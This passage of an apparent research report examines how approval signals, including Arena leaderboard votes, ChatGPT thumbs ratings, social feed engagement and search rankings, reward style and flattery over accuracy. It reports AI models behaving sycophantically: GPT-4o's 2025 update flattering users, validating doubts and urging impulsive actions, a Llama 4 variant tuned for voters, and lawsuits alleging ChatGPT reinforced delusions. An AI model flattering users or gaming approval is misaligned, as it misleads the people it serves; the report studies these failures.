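LMSYS added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation, which are an answer's length and its number of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The calculation estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, and rates each model with these features held equal.

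Length mattered most by far. Its coefficient was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One unit on the normalised scale for length turns an even match into a win rate of 56%. The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank by votes | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
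| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

A longer answer may be better, for example because it explains its reasoning, so these figures don't prove that padding misled voters. When the longer answer is better, style control removes some real quality along with the padding. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

In 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using an AI model to classify tone on a scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost narrowly even to very negative answers, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. The plain, factual tone that many people would associate with reliability was a disadvantage, much as crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment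 judged cautious answers more harshly than assertive ones. But part of the difference may come from what people asked, since a question about tax law calls for a more neutral tone than a request for a birthday poem.

Style control adjusts for length and formatting, which are proxies for the real concern that a polished answer may hide an error. The factuality audit checks for errors directly. Arena now argues that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself, because a chatbot has to communicate well.

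### Models tuned for the voters

In April 2025 Meta showed how far a company could get by optimising for Arena's voters. It entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which reached second place. Meta released a different version to the public, which came 32nd when Arena tested it, according to Goedecke's *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its rules.

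The experimental version wrote long, cheerful answers full of emojis. In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, it answered a request for the time with several bulleted options. Its rank fell once Arena controlled for style and tone. The 30-place gap shows that a company can win many votes without offering the public a better model. It doesn't show that the experimental version made more false claims, because ranks don't measure accuracy.

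Meta had also tried out many versions before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 unnamed Meta models on the leaderboard in March 2025 alone, and 10 from Google between January and March. Arena let companies test such models privately and published a score only for the one they released. Eight of the paper's thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard.

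Private testing can raise a company's score in two ways. One is luck, because every rating contains some random error and the highest of many ratings is probably too high. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names and got 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models in between. The margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. With errors of that size, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average, the gap between first and fifth place in November 2026.

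Arena replied that this advantage is smaller in practice, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in after the release. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as Arena had capacity for. Cohere itself had tested nine versions. In September 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that models a company had tested anonymously would be labeled "preliminary" until enough new votes had arrived.

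The company also has an advantage that new votes don't remove, because the versions really differ and it keeps the one voters like best. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well on internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, though luck may explain part of this gap too. Arena considers such selection useful because it helps companies find their best models, which is true if "best" means most liked. The effect on accuracy is like that of sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest approval, except that the company is choosing between whole models.

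Companies can also train on data from the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tests. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of voters. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn what this kind of test rewards, but it doesn't show how many votes the model would gain.

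Willison thought Arena had skipped the main issue in its first response, which was that companies could try dozens of models and publish only the best score. He wanted Arena to note beside each leading model how many versions its maker had tested and how the others had scored.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations should help voters judge accuracy, since a link lets them check a claim in seconds. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes on models with web search, collected over seven weeks in spring 2025. Answers with more citations won more often. The researchers then had a language model read the cited pages in about 800 conversations and decide whether each page supported the claim it was cited for.

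Citations that supported a claim raised an answer's chance of winning (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). An irrelevant citation might link to a loosely related page or accompany a conclusion that the source didn't draw. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters apparently rewarded the presence of links without opening many of them.

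This result bears more directly on truth than the findings on length do, because a citation is supposed to provide evidence for a claim and an irrelevant one doesn't. But a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. The analysis is also correlational, so an answer with more citations may have won for another reason, such as covering more of the question.

Another comparison is more favourable to voters. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text leaderboard with and without web search, and hid the search version's citations. Voters had no clear preference overall, but they significantly preferred the search version on requests to look up a fact. Its answers tended to contain more precise dates, names and numbers. Voters may have recognised better information, or they may have liked the precision, which an invented number would also provide.

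### How much a vote is worth

The harshest critics think the votes contain hardly any information. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has nearly twice the area. In another, the voter preferred an answer that misplaced one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz* to one that placed it correctly.

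If voters had chosen at random, a reviewer with a firm opinion would have disagreed with about half of them, so Surge's figure implies that the votes are no better than noise. That is hard to reconcile with a check of 100 Search Arena votes, in which Miroyan and colleagues found that three experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. Surge doesn't explain how it chose its 500 votes or how many of the disagreements concerned facts rather than taste, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need paid evaluators. Its two examples show that voters sometimes reward clear errors, but they don't show how often this happens.

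Goedecke gives a less dismissive explanation for bad votes. Anybody could see that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, but as models improve, fewer people can judge their answers. Goedecke used the leaderboard to ask about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India, got two detailed answers that stressed different motives, and couldn't tell which was better. A voter who can't tell has little to go on except length and manner. Goedecke adds that people find out which model helps them when they need a program to work, but not when they are only comparing answers.

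People choosing models for work seem to have favoured different ones from Arena voters, at least in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood 20th on Arena in April of that year, but it was the most used model that month on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, suggested OpenRouter's usage figures as an alternative ranking because its customers have a reason to choose well. Those customers also care about price, and a single large customer can shift the figures. The pattern had changed by November 2026, when Claude models took six of the top ten places in Arena's text ranking, after an audit in which accuracy tended to lower their scores.

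Arena has tried to reduce noise and bias in its votes. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users whose voting looks arbitrary. In May 2026 it reported two biases in votes from a new format that interrupts an ordinary chat with a comparison. Voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases.

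Such corrections can't supply knowledge that the voters lacked. Arena now also uses past votes to rank models without new voting. Two weeks after the factuality audit, it announced AutoEvals in its *Product Changelog*, which score models with preference models fitted to millions of those votes.

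## How AI companies responded when users rewarded agreement

Besides leaderboard votes, which come from outside their products, AI companies collect reactions from their own customers. They decide how much these reactions count in training a model and in choosing whether to release it. OpenAI has described two episodes, in April and August 2025, in which it had to weigh users' reactions to ChatGPT. Such cases can show that companies face real pressure to flatter users and can resist it, but not how often they give in, because companies mostly write about the episodes that users noticed.

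### The update that OpenAI withdrew

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several rewards at once, for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the Model Spec (its published rules for its models' behaviour), and that users like. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The addition was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

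The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and the users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 0.4 points above a flattering answer, while users' ratings score it 1 point below. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the correction still leads by 0.12 points. If they make up 40%, the same scores put it 0.16 points behind, and training then favours flattery.

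OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release. It did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

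The company therefore used approval both as a reward in training and as evidence for the release. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' choices between answers and how much they used the product. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in it.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, and Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted recent updates had made it "too sycophant-y and annoying". Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about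 a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help when users eventually discover that an answer was bad, as when a business plan fails, but it helps less when they stay misinformed and satisfied. In the fuller account, OpenAI promised measures that depend less on users' opinions. It would test for sycophancy before each launch, and would block a launch over problems such as deception even when trials with users went well.

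The thumbs-up reward's share of the blame is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without that reward. OpenAI also didn't mention competitors in its account, and a monopolist could have made the same mistake. The update failed conspicuously, but a milder one that pleased people without annoying them might have passed the same checks and drawn no complaints.

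### The model that users wanted back

When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores to reward less sycophantic answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on fixed test messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the model that replaced it. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI also found that the new model gave 44% fewer answers with a major factual error.

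From 7 August 2025, customers lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, with "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025). Many customers objected. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake, and by 12 August all paying users could choose GPT-4o again.

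Users complained of too much flattery in April and too little warmth in August. These complaints are compatible, partly because the version of GPT-4o that people wanted back in August was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Users may also like a moderate amount of agreement best, as participants seemed to in Naveed and Fain's experiment, and the two complaints may have come from different people.

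The August protest was about more than warmth. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Lai concludes that losing the choice of model helped turn private grievances into a collective protest, though the data show only an association. The posts came from 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

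Some protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy, but Keeman and Keeman (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* that the models had not. The researchers ran 14 scripted emotional conversations with GPT-4o, the intermediate o4-mini and the small GPT-5-mini, and scored 2,100 replies with their own AI-based assessment software. All three models averaged between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.2 against 8.4), but slightly more likely to give advice it should have left to professionals.

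Keeman and Keeman's result raises the possibility that what people experienced as lost empathy was a change in something else, such as tone or how readily the model raised the alarm. It doesn't show that the protesters imagined the difference, because Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to "be warm", didn't test the main GPT-5 model, didn't measure flattery, and used a scale on which nearly every answer scored close to the top.

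OpenAI then tried to make GPT-5 more likeable without making it more sycophantic. Futurism reported that Altman promised a personality that was warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". The company added phrases like "Good question" and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism pointed out that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising users' messages differs from flattering them. The difference presumably depends on whether the model also praises bad questions. OpenAI also offered four preset personalities, including Cynic and Listener, so that users could choose a manner without changing the default for everyone. According to VentureBeat, the company said all four met its standard for sycophancy.

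GPT-4o stayed available to paying users for another six months, with restrictions. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions of it as the date approached.

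OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates demand for the model, because free users couldn't choose it and paying users had to switch to it from the default. The protesters lost GPT-4o, but the company said that feedback from the model's supporters "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Users' reactions continued to shape ChatGPT's tone after that. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update that reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. Raters in earlier experiments also disliked expressions of doubt. OpenAI said the update also made answers more accurate, which would make some caveats unnecessary, but the notes give no figures. Another update two weeks later removed teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which seem designed to keep people talking. Responding to users can therefore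 also make an assistant less manipulative.

### How users notice flattery

Some users try to detect sycophancy themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, dating from July to December 2025. Many people simply noticed the superlatives. Others ran small experiments:

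- They proposed ideas that they knew were bad, to see whether ChatGPT would object. One user did this with a startup's business plans and got approval every time.
- They asked the same question with a different slant and watched for contradictions.
- They put the same request to a rival such as Claude or Gemini, which sometimes criticised what ChatGPT had praised.

The last method is the benefit optimists expect from competition, but it takes effort, and these users were interested enough in the problem to discuss it online. Their judgements weren't always reliable either. One user remembered GPT-4o's April release as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, roughly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

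Some users who noticed the flattery wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, or stopped hinting at the answer they wanted. Others skipped the compliments, and a few changed assistants. One moved to Grok after it called an offensive joke rude. But Lai's collection also includes a protester who wondered about getting used to Gemini now that GPT-4o was gone. A company can lose customers by flattering too much or by seeming too cold, so the threat of switching pushes it in both directions.

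Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and 10.0% expressed positive ones. People who were isolated or coping with trauma often valued the affirmation, and some said it had saved their lives. The researchers had searched for posts about flattery and based these percentages on word lists, so the figures are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general, but they do show that a company would hear from users on both sides.

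### What developers have measured since

Among the statements considered here, Anthropic's has the most detailed figures. The company compared its models in long simulated conversations, with one AI model playing the user and another grading the result. Anthropic reported that the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Claude Opus 4.1.

Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models did much worse in a harder test, in which they had to continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun, some of them sycophantically. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These rates may make the models look worse than they are, because Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that had clearly gone wrong. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency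 in Opus, which it thinks probably explains Opus's lower score. So even while working against sycophancy, Anthropic gave up some resistance to it to make the assistant more pleasant.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An AI grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). Users who told a one-sided story and strongly wanted to hear that they were right got the least independent advice.

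Anthropic then created artificial conversations based on the ways people push back on relationship advice. Claude wrote two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, so users' approval played no part in that stage of training. Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it was less sycophantic on other subjects too. Anthropic says much else changed between the two models, so it can't tell how much of the drop came from this training.

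| Comparison | What the company measured | Change in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Answers to fixed test messages | −64% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Answers to real users in early trials | −69% (free), −75% (paying) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to the 4.5 models | Long simulated conversations | −70% to −85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | Continuing sycophantic conversations about relationships | About −50% |

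The rows aren't comparable with one another because each company wrote its own tests and graded its own models. GPT-5's training also rewarded a low sycophancy score, so its result on fixed messages is less surprising than its result from real use.

Outside tests are less encouraging. In *The Age of AI Flattery*, Rozado simulated 2,400 conversations in which a user challenged the assistant's first answer. Some models flattered the user in about 10% of their replies to the challenge and others in more than 50%, and newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often flattered more than their predecessors. The test was informal and counted any hint of praise as flattery, even when the assistant stood by its answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of 102 models, which counted arguments rather than compliments, found no significant trend since 2024.

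### The states' lawsuits

In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also accuse OpenAI of putting profit before safety.

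OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuits by saying that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer.

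Many of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study believed that companies make chatbots agreeable on purpose, to keep people subscribing. OpenAI has not acknowledged doing this. In its account of April 2025, it says that several changes combined to make the model more agreeable than it intended, and that it then trusted users' approval over its own testers' doubts. Whether anyone at the company wanted a more agreeable model in order to keep customers can't be determined from its public statements, though internal records could show it.

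## What social feeds and search rankings reward

Social feeds and search engines ranked content by people's reactions long before AI companies trained chatbots on such reactions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter (now X) ranked posts in April 2023. Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including whether a user would share a post, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it. Most studies of such systems have measured something other than accuracy, such as anger or spam.

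### What people pass on

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, did measure accuracy. They collected about 126,000 chains of retweets (posts that users share with their own followers) from 2006 to 2017, each spreading a claim that fact-checkers had investigated. The six fact-checking organisations they used agreed with one another on 95% to 98% of verdicts.

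People were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after the researchers adjusted for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, whereas the top 1% of retweet chains that spread false claims reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Automated accounts didn't explain the difference, because they spread true and false claims about equally.

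Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false claims were more novel, differing more than true ones from what the users who retweeted them had seen in the previous 60 days. Replies to false claims expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy and trust. Novelty is a plausible reason for the retweets, since people who invent a story can make it as surprising as they like, but the researchers don't say that novelty caused them.

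A claim can spread through many chains, each starting with one person's post, so the size of one chain doesn't show how many people heard the claim. True claims were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 chains. If 2,000 people independently report an earthquake, the news may reach more readers than a hoax that spreads in one long chain, even though each report spreads less. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true ones averaged more shares. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that study less conclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news became more common.

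Fact-checking organisations choose which claims to investigate, which could have skewed the sample. To test this, three students checked 13,240 chains about claims those organisations hadn't covered, and the results were nearly identical.

People may retweet a false claim because they believe it, or because they care about something other than its truth. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, ran two experiments with headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. Half of the headlines provoked outrage. In one experiment, 745 people judged how accurate the headlines were, and on average they could tell true from false. In the other, another 730 people said how likely they would be to share each headline. They were more willing to share the ones that provoked outrage, but about equally willing to share true and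 false ones.

In this report's opening example, everybody who noticed an error voted for the correct answer. People who share a headline to express anger or loyalty may share it even if they notice an error, so helping them spot errors might not change what they share. The evidence for this is indirect, because one group judged accuracy and another judged sharing, and nobody actually posted anything. Costello and colleagues' participants, who wrote their own posts about conspiracy theories, seemed more reluctant to spread a doubtful claim.

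False headlines had no advantage in this experiment, which presented true and false headlines at the same two levels of outrage. False claims may therefore have done better on Twitter because they were more surprising or disgusting, rather than because people prefer falsehood itself.

McLoughlin and colleagues also analysed more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. As a proxy for accuracy, they rated the website behind each link instead of the claim itself. The odds that replies to a tweet expressed outrage were on average 1.86 times as high when the tweet linked to a less trustworthy site. Posts that provoked outrage got more shares whether or not the site was trustworthy, and on Twitter the researchers found no consistent difference in this pattern between the two kinds of site.

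In the Facebook data, people more often shared a link without opening it when it had drawn many angry reactions, and slightly more so if the site was untrustworthy. Other emotional reactions had similar effects. McLoughlin and colleagues add that some angry readers may be objecting to a false story. A ranking system that counts their reactions as interest would promote the story because people had noticed it was false.

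### A feed ranked by what users say they want

These findings concern what people share and don't show how much a ranking system adds. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, as in a chronological feed. A browser extension hid the page during collection, and participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

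The researchers measured emotion, hostility and users' wishes, but not accuracy. This table shows how Twitter's ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| How much the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

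The ranked feed also contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the other political side (both +0.24), and it left readers with a worse opinion of that side. Users' choices of whom to follow don't explain why the ranked feed was angrier than the chronological one, because both feeds reflect those choices.

Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. But when asked, users said they wanted the political tweets in that feed less than those in the chronological one. Time spent and stated preferences are both forms of approval, and a company that measures only one can miss a conflict between them.

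Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

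Much of that improvement came from the third feed showing fewer tweets by political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own group, but about as much towards the opponents as before. A feed based on what readers say they want may therefore be more pleasant but challenge them less, much like Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers. In a variant, the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring the one less hostile towards the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

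The simulation could use only the 20 or so tweets each person had rated, half of which Twitter's ranking had picked. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from political opponents if the pool had included any. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It is unclear how long the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

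Those experiments changed the feed for some users while everybody else's posts stayed the same, so they couldn't show how a ranking affects what people write.

### When creators respond to the ranking

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who know how the platform ranks posts and decide what to make. Each creator chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of clickbait, g. In the paper's simplest example,

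engagement = q + g

user's benefit = q − g/t + α

creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for clickbait, α is what she gets from a post that took no effort, and γ is the effort clickbait takes relative to quality, which is less than 1. The platform shows her the post with the highest engagement, excluding any that would give her a negative benefit, because she would ignore those. The creator of the post she sees earns 1.

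Clickbait raises engagement as much as quality does and is easier to produce, so creators use as much of it as the user will accept. Suppose a user accepts one unit of clickbait in a post with no quality, and one more for each unit of quality the creator adds. Any more clickbait would outweigh the benefit she gets from the post and drive her away. The highest-quality posts therefore contain the most clickbait.

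Rivalry pushes the most expensive posts up to a cost of 1, which is all that a creator can earn. The model gives these results for such posts:

| Cost of clickbait, γ | Quality | Clickbait | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0 |

The quality of posts falls when clickbait takes more effort to make, because creators still need clickbait to win and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the average quality users see also falls if all users have the same tolerance for clickbait. They suggest that a platform might get better posts by publishing its ranking formula, since creators would waste less effort working out how to exploit it.

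The last column shows why users can do worse than with random recommendations. When clickbait takes no effort, competing creators add so much of it that users get no net benefit from any post. If the platform picked posts at random, creators would have no reason to invest in either quality or clickbait, and the user would get a benefit of 1, the value of a post made without effort. When users differ in their tolerance for clickbait, either system can be better for them. A platform may also get less engagement in the long run by ranking for engagement than by ranking for quality, because creators who each target a different group of users have less reason to invest in quality.

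Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and clickbait in Milli and colleagues' data. They measured quality by a tweet's likes and clickbait by its author's anger, and found a weak positive correlation (0.13 in the ranked feed). But likes are a form of approval, so the correlation may mean only that people like angry tweets.

Quality in the model isn't the same as accuracy, although the paper mentions time-consuming fact-checking as one reason quality is expensive. The model also assumes that users can judge a post correctly before they read it. They can therefore see that clickbait will annoy them, and creators have to offer quality to make up for it. A false claim that readers can't recognise as false would raise engagement without driving anybody away, so its author wouldn't have to make up for it.

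### Authors who rewrite pages to climb a ranking

Website owners respond to search rankings in a similar way. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, point out that standard theories of how to order search results treat the pages as fixed, even though their owners change them to rank higher.

Researchers study this behaviour in contests. *CSP* (2025), which presents software for simulating these contests, explains how they work. Each author starts with a given page about a search query. In every round, the authors edit their pages, the search engine ranks the pages, and the authors see the ranking and their rivals' pages before they edit again.

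Authors whose pages lose in search rankings tend to copy the winner, so the pages become more alike. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports this copying in contests between people, between AI agents, and between people and AI agents. Copying makes sense for authors who don't know exactly what the search engine rewards. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) describes an equilibrium in which they all imitate pages that ranked first earlier, because this limits their worst-case loss.

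If the top-ranked page contains an error, competing pages may copy that too. A searcher who checks the first page against a second would then find the same error and become more confident in it.

Copying can also make a ranking rule backfire. Search engines traditionally put the page most likely to be relevant first, but *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proves that this isn't always the best policy once authors respond to it. Suppose that 60% of people who search for "jaguar" want the animal and 40% want the car, and that two authors each want to rank first. A page about the car would always rank below one about the animal, so both authors write about the animal, and the 40% who want the car find nothing about it. If the engine gave each kind of page the top spot half of the time, it would often show the page less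 likely to be relevant first, but an author would no longer lose anything by writing about the car.

These contests measure relevance to a query rather than accuracy, and they mostly exclude harmful edits by design. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) says that it, like earlier work in the field, considers only changes that don't make a page worse. The contests therefore show how authors respond to a ranking, but not whether they could climb it by adding falsehoods.

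### Spam in product reviews

On the real web, some authors do make pages worse. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) studied product reviews, which often contain affiliate links. A reviewer can earn a commission if a reader follows such a link to a shop, so the reviewer gains from a high ranking and a recommendation that people act on, whether or not the product is good.

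The researchers ran 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They collected the top 20 results about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that searches a fixed collection of web pages and that spammers have no reason to target. They also sorted the websites that appeared most often into categories, including spam, meaning product lists that seemed machine-made and had no real editorial content.

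| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent websites |
|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of all pages in ChatNoir's collection had affiliate links, but most pages in the collection aren't reviews, so ChatNoir's search results are a better benchmark. ChatNoir still returned fewer reviews than the commercial engines did, which explains part of the gap in affiliate links.

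Pages near the top of the commercial engines' results had more affiliate links, and their text was longer and more repetitive. These are averages over millions of results, so the number of affiliate links doesn't predict where a particular page will rank. It is unclear whether the links helped the pages rank higher or whether owners who earn commissions work harder on their ranking.

All of these measures are stand-ins for quality. Bevendorff and colleagues didn't check whether the reviews were true or whether the reviewers had tried the products. An honest reviewer may earn commissions, and a repetitive review can be right about which product is best. The measure of repetition, the share of different words in a text, also tends to fall as texts get longer, so a review can look repetitive just because it is long.

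Google made eleven major ranking updates during the year, and spam sites often disappeared from the results within two weeks of an update. Pages with many affiliate links then slowly regained their positions until the next update. Some websites began as seemingly legitimate review sites and later switched to mass-produced spam, which suggests that their owners built up a good ranking and then exploited it.

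The engines made some progress against affiliate spam overall. Google's results contained somewhat less of it at the end of the year than at the beginning. Bing started with far more, but between February and August 2023 the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70%. The researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had acted against spam or had benefited from Google's updates. Meanwhile, the text in all three engines' results became more repetitive, so removing the worst spam may not have improved the remaining pages.

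Google's updates to its search ranking resemble an AI company's attempts to correct its preference model. The ranking is an imperfect measure of what searchers want, and writers learn to satisfy the ranking instead of the searcher. Each correction works until writers find another weakness in the ranking.

### Pages that compete to persuade a model

An assistant with web search writes its answer from the pages it reads, so website owners need a search engine to rank their pages highly and a model to rely on them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested what makes a model rely on a page.

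The researchers collected controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find paragraphs that argued for "yes" and for "no". A model then read one paragraph from each side and was told to answer using only those two paragraphs. A paragraph's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it. To separate causes from correlations, they also had a language model edit the paragraphs and measured how the win rates changed.

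Edits that made a paragraph more relevant to the question raised its win rate the most. Adding an opening sentence to state that the text was about the question was enough, although this added no evidence. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, made no difference or reduced the win rate.

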